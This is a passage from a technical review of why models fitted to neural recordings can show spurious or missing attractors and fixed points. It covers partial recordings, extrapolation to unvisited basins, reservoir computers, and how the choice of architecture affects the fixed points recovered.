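This is the standard formula for linear regression. P S Pᵀ is the covariance among the recorded neurons, and P B S Pᵀ is the covariance between their activity and the total input they receive from the network. If the recording includes every neuron and ρ is 0, then P = I, the two copies of S cancel, and A = B.

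The effect of missing neurons is easier to see with the recorded neurons (r) and the hidden ones (h) in separate blocks. With ρ = 0, the formula becomes

A = B_rr + B_rh S_hr S_rr⁻¹

The first term contains the true connections among the recorded neurons. In the second term, S_hr S_rr⁻¹ gives the best linear estimate of the hidden activity from the recorded activity. The fit therefore attributes input from the hidden neurons to the recorded neurons that are correlated with them. More data from the same neurons does not shrink the second term. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) derives a similar bias for nonlinear networks, with the average Jacobian in place of the connection matrix.

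### A case with two neurons

Suppose neuron 2 drives neuron 1 with strength g, there are no other connections, and the experimenter records only neuron 1. Measure time in units of τ, set ρ to 0, and scale the noise so that an isolated neuron has variance 1:

dz₁/dt = −z₁ + gz₂ + ξ₁,  dz₂/dt = −z₂ + ξ₂

Once the network has settled into its steady state, the variances and the covariance stop changing. Setting their rates of change to zero gives

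−2S₂₂ + 2 = 0, so S₂₂ = 1
−2S₁₂ + gS₂₂ = 0, so S₁₂ = g/2
−2S₁₁ + 2gS₁₂ + 2 = 0, so S₁₁ = 1 + g²/2

The fitted model has a single weight, from neuron 1 to itself:

A = gS₁₂/S₁₁ = g²/(2 + g²)

For g = 4, the weight is 16/18, or about 0.89, and the time constant is 1/(1 − 16/18) = 9. Both true time constants are 1, and neuron 1 has no connection to itself. In slides on the paper, Qian and colleagues call this false self-connection a "spurious autapse". When neuron 1 is very active, neuron 2 has probably been driving it and still is. High activity in neuron 1 therefore predicts more input, which a model with one unit can represent only as self-excitation. The weight depends on g², so an inhibitory connection has the same effect.

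With the same noise, the fitted model has variance 1/(1 − A) = 1 + g²/2, which is exactly the variance of neuron 1, so comparing variances would not reveal the mistake. Comparing correlations over time would, because the correlation between activity and its value five time units earlier is 0.04 for neuron 1 but 0.57 in the fitted model. The recording thus contains evidence against the long time constant, but fitting a model only to predict the next moment doesn't use it. A model with one hidden unit could reproduce the correlation at every delay, with both time constants correct.

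### Which circuits give misleading fits

The outcome depends on whether the source network is normal, meaning that its connection matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors. Networks with symmetric connections, including the classic line attractor, are normal. Qian and colleagues proved that, for normal networks, the longest fitted time constant never exceeds the longest true one when ρ is 0. They also proved that the fit recovers a symmetric line attractor if its slow eigenvalue is close enough to 1. For normal networks in general, the proof limits the range of the eigenvalues but not the gaps between them, so the score can still be misleading.

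A real line attractor will look less persistent than it is. Suppose its slow pattern is spread evenly over the neurons and all its other time constants equal τ₂. If the recording includes a fraction f of the neurons, the formula gives a longest fitted time constant of

fτ₁ + (1 − f)τ₂

With true time constants of 1,000τ and 1.25τ and 5% of neurons recorded, the longer one is estimated at about 51τ, and the line attractor score is still 5.4. With 0.1% recorded, the estimate drops to 2.2τ and the score to 0.85, so a real line attractor would be missed at the usual threshold. The independent noise in each neuron masks the slow pattern they share. A latent variable model that separates shared activity from each neuron's own noise should do better.

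Non-normal networks produce the opposite error. Qian and colleagues analyzed a feedforward chain in which the experimenter records only the last d stages. In the limit of a very long chain, the fitted model has the correct connections between the recorded stages, but the earliest of them also excites itself with a weight of 1. The model therefore has one eigenvalue of 1 and d − 1 eigenvalues of 0, which makes it a perfect line attractor. This happens because the earliest recorded stage receives slow input from the unrecorded stages upstream, and the model can reproduce the effect of that input only through self-excitation.

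If only the last neuron is recorded, the fitted time constant is τ multiplied by the ratio of that neuron's variance to an isolated neuron's, as in the two-neuron case. For a chain of D neurons, this ratio is roughly 2√(D/π), which gives a fitted time constant of about 11τ for 100 neurons and 113τ for 10,000.

Even when every neuron in a chain is recorded, the fitted eigenvalues can be misleading because they are extremely sensitive to errors in the estimated connections. If a fit to a 25-stage chain adds a false connection of strength 0.001 from the last stage back to the first, the magnitude of the eigenvalues rises from 0 to 0.001^(1/25) ≈ 0.76, and the longest time constant rises from τ to about 4τ.

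The other non-normal networks in the paper have low-rank connectivity, a popular choice in models of cortex. Here B = MNᵀ, where M and N each have r columns. Activity along the columns of N drives activity along the columns of M. If the two sets of columns are orthogonal, this activity does not feed back, and every eigenvalue of B is zero. The two-neuron circuit is the smallest example, with r = 1.

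Qian and colleagues state that when connections are strong, the fitted model has r eigenvalues close to 1, so it appears to have a line, plane or higher-dimensional attractor. This claim can't hold for every recorded fraction f, because fitting a complete recording returns B, whose eigenvalues are all zero. If the patterns have random orientations and the connections are very strong, the formula gives a fitted time constant of about (2/f − 1)τ. The table compares this with the line attractor above.

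| Fraction of neurons recorded | Line attractor (true value 1,000τ) | Low-rank network (true value τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11τ | 199τ |
| 5% | 51τ | 39τ |
| 25% | 251τ | 7τ |
| 50% | 501τ | 3τ |
| 100% | 1,000τ | τ |

When 5% of the neurons are recorded, the two circuits look similarly persistent. At 1%, the circuit without a line attractor looks far more persistent than the circuit with one. An experimenter who can record many neurons could repeat the fit on random subsets of different sizes. In these examples, a real slow direction becomes slower as the subset grows, while a false one becomes faster.

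The simulations broadly agree with the theory. With 5% of the neurons recorded for a limited time, a rank-2 network gave a false line attractor and a rank-3 network gave a false plane attractor. Each attractor has one dimension fewer than the theory predicts for unlimited data. Latent linear models fitted to the same activity also had a few time constants that were much too long.

Real circuits are probably closer to the non-normal case, for two reasons that Müller, Hennig and colleagues (2026) give in *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics*. The first is Dale's law, the rule that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, so connections between an excitatory and an inhibitory neuron cannot be symmetric. The second is that brains contain feedforward circuits.

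### Nonlinear networks

In a nonlinear network, an overestimated eigenvalue can also create new fixed points. Consider a single unit that follows

τ dx/dt = −x + a tanh(x)

If a is at most 1, the only fixed point is x = 0. If a is 1.2, that point is unstable and two others, near ±0.79, are stable. Overestimating a could therefore make a leaky unit look like a one-bit memory. In a linear model, an eigenvalue above 1 would make the activity grow forever, which would contradict the data. The tanh function keeps the activity bounded, so a nonlinear model can have such an eigenvalue and still fit the data.

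Qian and colleagues tested this with a low-rank, non-normal network of 500 tanh units. Its two nonzero eigenvalues were 0.5 ± 0.5i, so small disturbances spiral back to zero with a time constant of 2τ. They fitted models to 5% or 10% of the units with four methods:

- maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, the regression described above
- CORNN, which turns the fit into a convex optimisation problem
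- backpropagation through time, the standard way to train recurrent networks
- FORCE, which updates the weights step by step with recursive least squares

All four methods produced models with the wrong attractors, even though the methods work quite differently. Many of the fits overestimated the eigenvalues, which turned the decaying spiral into a limit cycle, an oscillation that never dies out. In further examples with rank-3 networks, the fitted models had false stable fixed points or lacked real ones.

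Adding hidden units to the model to stand for the missing neurons does not always correct the eigenvalues. The researchers used backpropagation through time to train a model with 200 hidden units on recordings of 50 of the 500 neurons in a non-normal network without low-rank structure. The eigenvalues were still too large. Hidden units make the correct solution possible, as in the two-neuron case, but they don't ensure that training finds it. The model also had fewer hidden units than the network's 450 unrecorded neurons.

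These tests show that the error can happen under favourable conditions, with known inputs or simple noise and the right model of a single neuron. They don't show how often it happens in practice, and the paper describes its empirical results as "proofs of concept rather than claims regarding frequency".

### Why small latent spaces favour attractors

Modellers usually choose the smallest number of latent variables that explains a set share of the variance. This favours attractors, because a few variables can produce a long memory only if at least one of them decays slowly. A chain of five stages with time constant τ holds a memory for about 5τ, but the integration test lasted 50τ. A linear model with five latent variables could therefore fit the data only with a large eigenvalue, whether or not the circuit had one.

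Variance is also a poor guide to how many latent variables a model of a chain needs. Near the end of a noise-driven chain of 500 neurons, Qian and colleagues' approximation for the covariance gives a correlation of about 0.96 between neighbouring stages, so one slow, shared component explains most of the variance. The small differences between stages explain very little, although they are the evidence that activity is moving along a chain. For the two integrator circuits, the usual rule would select at most two latent variables.

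The same problem can arise even when the recording includes every neuron, because the small latent space still discards the additional dimensions. A good fit with few variables shows that a low-dimensional description is adequate for the recorded activity, but not that the circuit stores its memory in a low-dimensional attractor. Qian and colleagues regard directly perturbing the activity as the obvious way to test whether it does.

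### False connections with every neuron recorded

In these tests, the fitted model described single neurons correctly, but most of the neurons were missing from the data. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, studied the reverse case, in which the data include every neuron but the model misdescribes how they behave. They found that even sophisticated methods tend to infer connections between strongly correlated but unconnected neurons. This bias persists regardless of data volume, according to Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020).

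For example, suppose neuron A drives B and B drives C. The activity of A and C is correlated, but a correct model has no direct connection between them because B accounts for the correlation. Now suppose C responds to B's activity over the past 50 milliseconds, while the model uses only B's current activity. A's activity contains information about B's recent past, so adding a false connection from A to C can improve the model's predictions. Strongly recurrent circuits are especially vulnerable to this error because their neurons are highly correlated.

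Not every mismatch has this effect. Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, analysed a linear model fitted to a network of tanh units. If the activity is Gaussian and the recording is complete, the mismatch multiplies all the connections from a given neuron by the same factor between 0 and 1, which weakens real connections without adding false ones.

Das and Fiete's result concerns connections, and false connections do not necessarily change the fixed points. But it shows that errors in a fitted model can have causes other than missing neurons or too little data. In the preprint, they suggest that strong noise or a large push away from equilibrium might reduce the bias.

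### When a wiring diagram or a larger recording helps

A wiring diagram, or connectome, can rule out some false attractors. If it contains no loops and no connections from a neuron to itself, all the eigenvalues of the connection matrix are zero, however strong the connections are. In the two-neuron example, a modeller who knew the wiring would include neuron 2 and leave out the self-connection, and both time constants would be correct for any g. But most circuits have loops, and the eigenvalues then depend on connection strengths and on properties of the neurons that a connectome doesn't fully determine.

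Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested how much a connectome helps in that situation. They gave the fitted network the source network's connections but not its single-neuron parameters, such as gains and biases. They then adjusted these parameters to match the activity of a subset of neurons. Two of their source networks used connectomes from fruit flies, one from the larva's motor system and one from the adult circuit that tracks head direction.

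With the connectome, a small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the unrecorded ones well above chance. The number needed depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on how many neurons it had. The predictions failed without the connectome, and the connectome alone was often insufficient. The abstract of a related talk on World Wide (2024), an online seminar platform, reports that recording a small subset removed the ambiguity and made the dynamics of the two networks agree.

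This result is the most promising one for circuits that experimenters can record only in part, but it concerns predicted activity, and accurate predictions don't guarantee correct fixed points. The method also requires a connectome, and complete ones exist only for small animals. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found that building models from a connectome is more likely to work if neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in real brains.

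Without a connectome, researchers can combine recordings of different neurons. Simeon's method estimates the covariance of each pair of neurons from the sessions that include both, then computes the connections from the full covariance matrix. If every pair appears together in some session, no neuron goes unrecorded, so in principle the bias from missing neurons disappears.

The assembled matrix can be very noisy. In simulated networks of 12 neurons, the error was 0.094 when all the neurons were recorded in every session. When only a third were recorded per session, the raw estimate had an error of 0.59, worse than random guessing at about 0.54. Additional constraints, including one against self-connections, reduced the error to 0.31. The constraint against self-connections would also exclude the false one in the two-neuron case.

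Small nervous systems are the best place to try this. According to the study that derived the bias for nonlinear networks, its coverage of 189 of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* greatly reduces the problem. If the worm's circuit were like the low-rank network in the table, recording that fraction at once would still give a time constant of 2.2τ instead of τ. This error is too small to suggest a line attractor with a long memory.

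In mammals, the numbers are much less favourable. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) analyses how accurately a partial recording of a simple network with two stable states determines the growth rate near the unstable point between those states. When the recording includes only a small part of the network, the error is proportional to the latent time constant divided by the square root of the number of recorded neurons. A time constant ten times as long therefore requires a hundred times as many recorded neurons for the same accuracy. In the paper's simulations, a network of neurons that respond in about a millisecond needed roughly a million neurons to sustain a time constant of seconds.

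The requirement is stricter for the low-rank, non-normal networks, because their bias depends on the fraction of neurons recorded. A recording of a million neurons would cover only 1% of a circuit of 100 million. If the connections in such a circuit were strong enough, the table's formula would give a time constant of 199τ, the same as for a recording of 10 neurons out of 1,000.

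## Fixed points in regions the data never visited

A recording shows how fast and in which direction a system moves, but only at the states it passed through. The data therefore constrain the fitted dynamics only along the recorded trajectories and, if the model is smooth, a short distance to either side. Everywhere else, the form of the model and the training procedure determine the fitted dynamics. A fixed point found there may be real, but the quality of the fit is almost no evidence either way.

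### A recording from one side of the flip-flop

Take the flip-flop without input, dz/dt = z − z³, and suppose that every recording starts above 0. The state moves to +1 and stays there, so no recording contains a negative state. Now consider this model:

dz/dt = z − z³ for z ≥ 0,  dz/dt = z for z < 0

This model reproduces every recording perfectly but has no fixed point at −1. A state that starts below 0 diverges to minus infinity. The join at 0 would not look suspicious, because the two halves have the same value, slope and curvature there.

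Many other models fit equally well. If dz/dt = z − cz³ below 0, the model has a stable point at −1/√c, which is −0.5 for c = 4 and −10 for c = 0.01. The eigenvalue there is −2 for every c. No number of further recordings that start above 0 can distinguish between these models.

An assumption about the form of the equations can determine the fixed points in a region without data. If the modeller allows only cubic polynomials, the data above 0 determine all four coefficients, and the fitted model has the correct fixed point at −1. A network of tanh units with no constant terms also has this point, but only because of its symmetry. Reversing the sign of the state reverses the velocity, so every fixed point has a mirror image, and the network would have a stable point at −1 even if the source system had none.

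### Which model classes can generalise

In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) proved general results of both kinds. They consider systems with several attractors, each with a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting states that lead to it. In the flip-flop, the positive states are the basin of +1. They call a problem "strictly learnable" if every model in the class that is correct in the recorded basins is also correct in the others.

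Their positive result concerns models built as weighted sums of functions from a fixed library, such as powers and products of the state variables. The best-known method of this type is SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics). If the library contains every term in the true equations, a single trajectory from one basin can determine the dynamics in all of them. This requires that no weighted sum of the library functions with at least one nonzero weight equals zero along the whole trajectory.

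A trajectory around the unit circle breaks this condition if the library includes squares, because x² + y² − 1 is always zero on the circle. Adding any multiple of that expression to the model changes the dynamics off the circle without affecting the fit. A recording of a system at rest is even less informative, since every library function is constant.

The library also has to contain the right functions. When the researchers left out the cubic term that their test system needed, SINDy's model was at best correct near the data. Including every conceivable function would leave the weights underdetermined. Göring and colleagues expect polynomials to be at best a convenient simplification for systems such as the brain.

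Their negative result concerns the class of all vector fields with continuous first derivatives, which flexible models such as recurrent networks can approximate. With data from only some of the basins, the problem is not strictly learnable, apart from an exceptional case in which trajectories in the unseen region wander through all of it. The proof starts from the true dynamics f and builds a competitor:

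g(x) = f(x) + Λ(x)(s(x) − f(x))

Λ is a smooth bump function that equals 1 in a small patch of the unseen basin and 0 outside a slightly larger one. The function s is any smooth dynamics with a stable fixed point inside the patch. Λ is zero in the recorded basin, so g and f agree exactly there, but g has a spurious stable fixed point in the other basin. Moving that point within the patch gives infinitely many such models.

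The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the whole recorded basin, but a real recording covers only a few trajectories within it. The same construction works in any gap between these trajectories, so a spurious fixed point can also appear inside the recorded basin.

### What training finds in practice

The theorem proves that wrong models exist, but training might still favour the right one. To find out, Göring and colleagues used the Duffing system, a damped oscillator:

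dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = −y/2 + x − x³/10

The system has stable points at x ≈ −3.16 and x ≈ 3.16 and a saddle at the origin. The researchers trained three kinds of model, 50 times each, on four trajectories from one basin. The models were a piecewise-linear recurrent network, a neural ordinary differential equation, and a reservoir computer. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed, so training adjusts only a linear readout. After training, the network runs by itself, using the readout's predictions as its input.

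All three kinds of model failed in the unseen basin. Trajectories that should have ended at the unseen stable point often went to the seen one, so the models lacked a fixed point that the real system has. The same architectures reproduced both basins when trained on data from both, so the failure was not due to a lack of flexibility. When the researchers trained the recurrent network on more data from one basin, its error in the other stayed high. Similar failures occurred in a second test system with two chaotic attractors.

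They traced the problem in recurrent networks partly to the starting weights. With the small random weights that modellers normally use, every network they examined began with a single stable fixed point, so training had to create any others. Larger starting weights produced more attractors but made the networks almost impossible to train.

Training could also destroy a correct fixed point. The researchers took 20 networks that were accurate in both basins and continued training them on data from only one basin. The error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error in the training basin stayed roughly the same, so someone who monitored only the fit would not have noticed the change.

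### Attractors that no one trained

Reservoir computers also show the opposite error. If the network's state is r, its fixed connections are W, and the input and readout weights are W_in and W_out, a common version runs by itself according to

r_{t+1} = tanh((W + W_in W_out) r_t + b)

where b is a fixed random vector. The regression chooses W_out to give the right output for the states that occurred in training. These states usually occupy a thin, low-dimensional part of a space with hundreds of dimensions. The same W_out then governs the motion everywhere else, where it may create fixed points, cycles or chaos.

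In *Multifunctionality in a Reservoir Computer*, Flynn, Tsachouridis and Amann (2020) trained a reservoir of 1,000 units to reproduce two chaotic attractors, using 200 time units of data from each, so that the starting state would determine which one it followed. The trained network also had several other attractors, which they named "untrained attractors". As they varied the reservoir's settings, one of these changed from a cycle to chaos through a series of period doublings. The untrained attractors also limited the range of settings in which the network could reproduce both targets.

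Network size may affect how trained and untrained attractors interact. *Seeing double with a multifunctional reservoir computer* (2023) cites work in which the two coexisted and interacted more in a network of 500 units than in one of 1,000. It also warns that noise could push a model of a safety-critical system into unintended behaviour.

The clearest evidence about fixed points comes from a source system that has none. Zaman, Khan and de Jong (2026), in *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing*, used the chaotic system

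dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = z,  dz/dt = −y − xz − yz − 0.75

The system has no fixed points, because one would need y = 0 and z = 0, where dz/dt = −0.75. Any fixed point in a model of it is therefore spurious. The researchers built reservoirs from oscillators coupled either all to all or in a ring, and trained each type at 420 combinations of coupling and forcing strength. Short-term prediction failed at 223 combinations with all-to-all coupling and at 75 with the ring. Yet even the ring reservoirs had fixed points across much of the range where they reconstructed the attractor accurately.

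In the example they examined, making the data more varied by adding trajectories that were still approaching the attractor moved the spurious fixed point but did not remove it, and its eigenvalues stayed similar. They eliminated it by rewriting the equation of one oscillator in the ring so that the oscillator must keep moving whenever all the others are at rest, which rules out fixed points for any readout. Short-term prediction then failed at 83 combinations, only slightly more than before. But a researcher would have to know that the source system has no fixed points before choosing this design, and whether it has any is usually what the researcher wants to find out.

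### Unseen attractors that models predicted correctly

Some reservoirs have predicted attractors absent from their training data. In *Model-free inference of unseen attractors*, Röhm, Gauthier and Fischer (2021) studied a four-variable system with no fixed points. At one setting, the system has two mirror-image cycles and a torus, on which the motion combines two frequencies. They trained a reservoir of 300 units on 11,000 points from a single noisy trajectory around one of the cycles. The reservoir reproduced the other cycle and the torus with low error. At another setting, with two chaotic attractors and a torus, it succeeded only partly.

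The noise was important because without it the trajectory settles onto the cycle, and the data contain no information about what happens beside it. Two features of the test made success easier than it would be with a real recording. The researchers tuned the reservoir's settings using an error measure computed from the true attractors, and they started each prediction with 1,000 points of true data from the new trajectory. A follow-up paper points out that the system had nearly reached its final attractor by the end of those points. The reservoir did contain the unseen attractors, but a researcher without those data would not have known where to look for them.

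That follow-up, *Learning unseen coexisting attractors* (Gauthier, Fischer and Röhm, 2022), replaced the random network with a weighted sum of constant, linear and quadratic terms in the current and previous states. The model was trained on 6,000 points from a trajectory approaching the torus. It predicted both unseen chaotic attractors, with a total error over all three attractors of 0.024, compared with 2.4 for the earlier reservoir. Given only one extra point of true data, it also assigned about 90 percent of starting states in the chaotic attractors' basins to the correct attractor.

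The true equations contain only constant, linear and quadratic terms, and the researchers chose the model's terms to match them. This success therefore illustrates the positive theorem about libraries. Gauthier and colleagues expect extrapolation to be harder if the true dynamics include terms that matter only in unvisited regions, such as the bump functions used in the proof of the negative theorem.

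In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) present a more surprising case, because their model had no such library. They trained a reservoir of 75 units on ten trajectories from one basin of the Duffing system on which the models of Göring and colleagues had failed, using the same parameters. The reservoir reproduced the stable point at 3.16, which was absent from the training data. In a sample of 36 predictions from both basins, only one went to the wrong point.

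The range of starting states probably explains much of the difference. Norton and colleagues drew the starting values of x and y from between −10 and 10. A trajectory that starts at rest at x = −10 swings to about +8 before it turns back, so data from one basin can surround the other stable point without settling there. The model then has to interpolate more than extrapolate. When they drew starting values from between −4 and 4, no trajectory had enough energy to circle both points, and the reservoir missed the stable point at 3.16 and had a spurious attractor near 1.11 instead. Göring and colleagues tested a region of area 40, smaller than the 64 covered by the narrower range of starting values. If their training trajectories started in the region they tested, the two studies agree.

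Norton and colleagues also tried a pendulum that comes to rest above one of three magnets. They trained a reservoir of 2,500 units on 100 trajectories that ended at one magnet. It predicted the right magnet 67 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for guessing the nearest one, and only 9 of 90,000 predictions ended at a spurious attractor. For one of the unseen magnets, however, the predicted pendulum settled into a small cycle at approximately the right location instead of coming to rest, so the reservoir got the fixed point's stability wrong.

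These predictions started from 100 points of true data. When they started from only 25, accuracy fell to 54 percent. In *Catch-22s of reservoir computing*, Zhang and Cornelius (2023) found that standard reservoirs needed far more data and identified the correct attractor only after receiving almost the entire trajectory leading to it.

Foundation models instead learn from many dynamical systems in advance, then reconstruct a new system from a short recording without further training. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025) reports that one such model, DynaMix, reproduces the shape and long-term statistics of attractors from systems it was not trained on. Predicting an attractor that the recording never approached is a different task. A short recording from one basin is still compatible with many systems, so the model's prediction would depend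 on which systems were in its training set.

Good reconstructions may also require little knowledge of the wider dynamics. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz, 2026) reduces DynaMix to a model with two parameters whose reconstructions remain highly competitive.

### Discarding fixed points far from the data

The usual safeguard is to discard any fixed point beyond a threshold distance from the recorded states. This removes many of the points that appear where no data constrained the fit, such as a stable point at −10 in a model of the flip-flop. But a large distance shows only that the data contain little evidence about the point, not that the point is spurious.

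In the one-sided recording of the flip-flop, the true stable point at −1 is at least one unit from every recorded state. A spurious point at −0.5 can be half as far away, so a distance threshold that keeps the true point would also keep the spurious one. Similarly, the spurious attractor of the Duffing reservoir with the narrow training range is about 4.3 units from the stable point where the training trajectories end, while the real unseen attractor is 6.3 units away.

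The filter can even discard a fixed point that must exist. Suppose a system obeys dr/dt = r − r³ and dθ/dt = 1, where r is the distance from the origin and θ is the angle. It settles into a cycle of radius 1 around an unstable fixed point at the origin. A recording made on the cycle stays at distance 1 from that point, but a closed orbit in any smooth two-variable system must have a fixed point inside it.

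This guarantee does not extend to three variables, and the chaotic system without fixed points is a counterexample. A two-variable model fitted to a rhythm in a larger circuit will therefore have a fixed point inside the cycle even if the circuit has none.

Fitted models may also get saddles wrong because recordings contain few states near them, and saddles often set the threshold for switching a memory. Distant fixed points can matter in chaotic systems too. In one benchmark, models missed a fixed point of the Rössler system that lay far from the data.

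A fixed point that passes the filter may still be spurious. False attractors caused by unrecorded neurons can lie among the recorded states. A fixed point for zero input can also lie in a region that the state crosses only during an input pulse. The recording constrains the dynamics there only with the pulse on, so the fixed point is an extrapolation unless the modeller knows how the input enters the equations.

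The threshold also depends on the latent coordinates, because changing coordinates can change distances. Measuring distance relative to the spread of the data in each direction corrects for affine changes but not for nonlinear ones. Reporting a distant fixed point with its distance is therefore better than deleting it. Unless the form of the true equations is known, checking the fixed point requires new data from that region, for example from an experiment that pushes the system there.

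## How the choice of model changes the fixed points recovered

The form of a model also affects its fixed points at states that the recording covers well. Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath (2022) measured this effect in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* by varying the model while keeping the source system the same.

### Gated networks and neural differential equations

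The main source systems were the Arneodo, Lorenz and Rössler systems, three sets of equations for chaotic motion in three variables. Random mixtures of the three variables determined the firing rates of 10 simulated neurons. Spike counts were drawn at random from those rates, averaging 1.6 to 1.9 spikes per time step. Each dataset had 1,600 segments of 70 steps.

All the models were sequential autoencoders, like LFADS, and had a readout of the correct form. They differed only in the generator, the part that runs forward from the estimated starting state. The generator was either a gated recurrent network (GRU) or a neural ordinary differential equation with 128 hidden units.

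On the Arneodo system, a gated network needed 10 latent variables to match the rate predictions of a neural differential equation with three. The differential equation's latent states were also more accurate. An affine function of the true state explained 94 percent of the variance in them, but at most 69 percent of the variance in the latent states of gated networks of any size.

The researchers started the standard fixed-point search from 1,024 states on each model's own trajectories and kept points where the squared speed fell below 10⁻¹⁰. They paired these points with the true fixed points and plotted the two sets of eigenvalues together. The table gives the true eigenvalues, calculated from the equations in the paper.

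| System | Fixed point | True eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Arneodo | Centre | 0.89, −0.94 ± 2.30i |
| Arneodo | Outer pair | −1.83, 0.41 ± 2.42i |
| Lorenz | Centre | 11.8, −2.67, −22.8 |
| Lorenz | Lobes | −13.9, 0.09 ± 10.2i |
| Rössler | Near the trajectories | −5.69, 0.10 ± 1.00i |
| Rössler | Far from the trajectories | 0.19, −0.000005 ± 5.43i |

Every model that predicted the rates well had the correct number of fixed points, three, for each of the Arneodo and Lorenz systems. For the Rössler system, every model recovered only one of the two fixed points. The other has a y-coordinate of about −28, while the trajectories stay above about −11.

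The model classes differed mainly in the eigenvalues at their fixed points. The neural differential equation with three latent variables matched most of the source system's eigenvalues well. Gated networks with 10 latent variables (25 for Lorenz and Rössler) had many extra directions in which disturbances decayed. A trajectory could therefore start far from the true states and fall toward them, which added activity that the source system does not have. Large neural differential equations had a milder version of this problem, with extra decaying oscillations. No model described the central Lorenz point well, because few trajectories pass near it.

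Gated networks with only three latent variables predicted the rates poorly and had inaccurate fixed points. According to the paper, one of them had growing oscillations around the lobe points, where the true oscillations decay. With the paper's parameters, however, the true oscillations also grow in both the Lorenz and Arneodo systems. The network may have exaggerated a real instability, or the paper's description of the network and the true system may be reversed. Around the Lorenz lobes, a disturbance grows by only about 6 percent per turn, so a small error in the eigenvalue can change the apparent stability.

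None of the fixed points in the table is stable. The test therefore measures how well these models recover saddles and unstable spirals in chaotic systems, but not how well they recover the stable points and line attractors that theories of memory rely on. The test also omitted external input.

### Why gated networks need extra dimensions

Without input, a GRU updates its state h as follows, where ∘ means multiplication unit by unit:

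h_t = g ∘ h_{t−1} + (1 − g) ∘ c,  c = tanh(r ∘ (Wh_{t−1} + b))

The gates g and r are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the previous state, and c is a proposed new state. Subtracting h_{t−1} from both sides gives the change in one step:

h_t − h_{t−1} = (1 − g) ∘ (c − h_{t−1})

Because 1 − g is never zero, the state is at a fixed point only when c equals h_{t−1} in every unit. The gate g therefore affects how fast the state moves but not where the fixed points are.

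This leaves little freedom when there are few units. With a single unit and r = 1, a fixed point must satisfy h = tanh(wh + b), which has at most three solutions. That is enough for a flip-flop, but a memory with three stable states along one latent variable needs five fixed points. The modeller would have to add units, and each one adds a latent variable and an eigenvalue. With a neural differential equation, the modeller can instead add hidden units to the velocity function without adding latent variables. With three latent variables, the gated network above has 36 adjustable numbers and the neural differential equation has 899.

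A GRU has at least one fixed point under any constant input, whatever data it was fitted to. If all its units start between −1 and 1, they stay there, because each unit's new state is a weighted average of its old state and a tanh. The update therefore maps a cube continuously to itself, and by Brouwer's theorem any such map has a fixed point. A GRU fitted to the previous section's chaotic system, which has no fixed points, would necessarily have a spurious one.

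Sedler and colleagues also removed features of the neural differential equation one at a time. Running it in discrete steps had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply, and by similar amounts, when they replaced the velocity network with a single tanh layer or made the model predict the next state instead of the change in state. Neural activity changes little from one time step to the next, so a model that predicts the next state must learn to copy the current one. A tanh unit copies values poorly. With a weight of 1, it turns 0.5 into 0.46, a loss of 8 percent in one step. These comparisons measured only the accuracy of the predicted rates, so they don't show which feature matters most for the fixed points.

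### Readouts that cannot hide latent activity

In practice, modellers don't know the form of the readout. In *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (2023), Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues simulated 12 neurons driven by the Arneodo system. Each neuron had a different sigmoid response, and the responses ranged from nearly linear to nearly a step. They kept the neural differential equation as the generator and compared three readouts: a linear readout, an ordinary multilayer network, and an approximately injective network. They call the model with the injective readout ODIN.

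A readout is injective if different latent states always give different predicted rates. Injectivity excludes variables like q in the earlier example, which add fixed points without affecting the predictions. It is stricter than observability, which allows two states to give the same rates at one moment if their later rates differ. Under an injective readout, any spurious latent activity changes the predicted rates, so training penalises it if it worsens the fit.

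ODIN's readout first pads the latent state with zeros until it has as many entries as there are neurons. It then applies 20 small updates of the form x → x + 0.1m(x), where m is a neural network, and finally an exponential. Suppose two different states x and y gave the same result after one update. Then

x − y = 0.1(m(y) − m(x))

This is impossible if m always changes by less than 10 times as much as its argument. ODIN does not enforce this limit, but running the updates backwards recovered the latent states with an R² of at least 0.988 for up to 10 latent variables.

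Unconstrained readouts did hide latent activity. In a simpler test where a linear readout was correct, the researchers fitted linear readouts with 10 latent variables. The readout matrix had an average effective rank of 3.74, so roughly six directions in the latent space had almost no effect on the predictions. We could learn very little about the neurons from any fixed points in those directions.

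With the sigmoid neurons and three latent variables, the true states explained 70 percent of the latent variance under the linear readout, 89 percent under the multilayer readout and 93 percent under ODIN's. When the models had more than three latent variables, accuracy fell rapidly with the multilayer readout but stayed high with ODIN's. A different injective network worked about as well, which suggests that injectivity explains the advantage.

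The evidence that injectivity improves fixed points is weaker. With three latent variables, the model with a linear readout and ODIN, whose readout is injective, both found three fixed points near the right places. ODIN's eigenvalues were also approximately correct at all three, but the model with the linear readout missed the rotation around the central point, probably because its dynamics had to compensate for the neurons' curved responses. A multilayer readout that was not constrained to be injective gave fixed points about as accurate as ODIN's, so the improvement came from allowing a curved readout. Injectivity should help most when a model has too many latent variables, but this comparison used the correct number.

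The search also used a much looser criterion than the 2022 study. It accepted points with speeds up to about 0.12, compared with 0.00001 in the earlier study, and merged candidates less than one unit apart. The two speed limits are not directly comparable because the latent units differ between models, but some of the accepted points could be slow points rather than fixed points.

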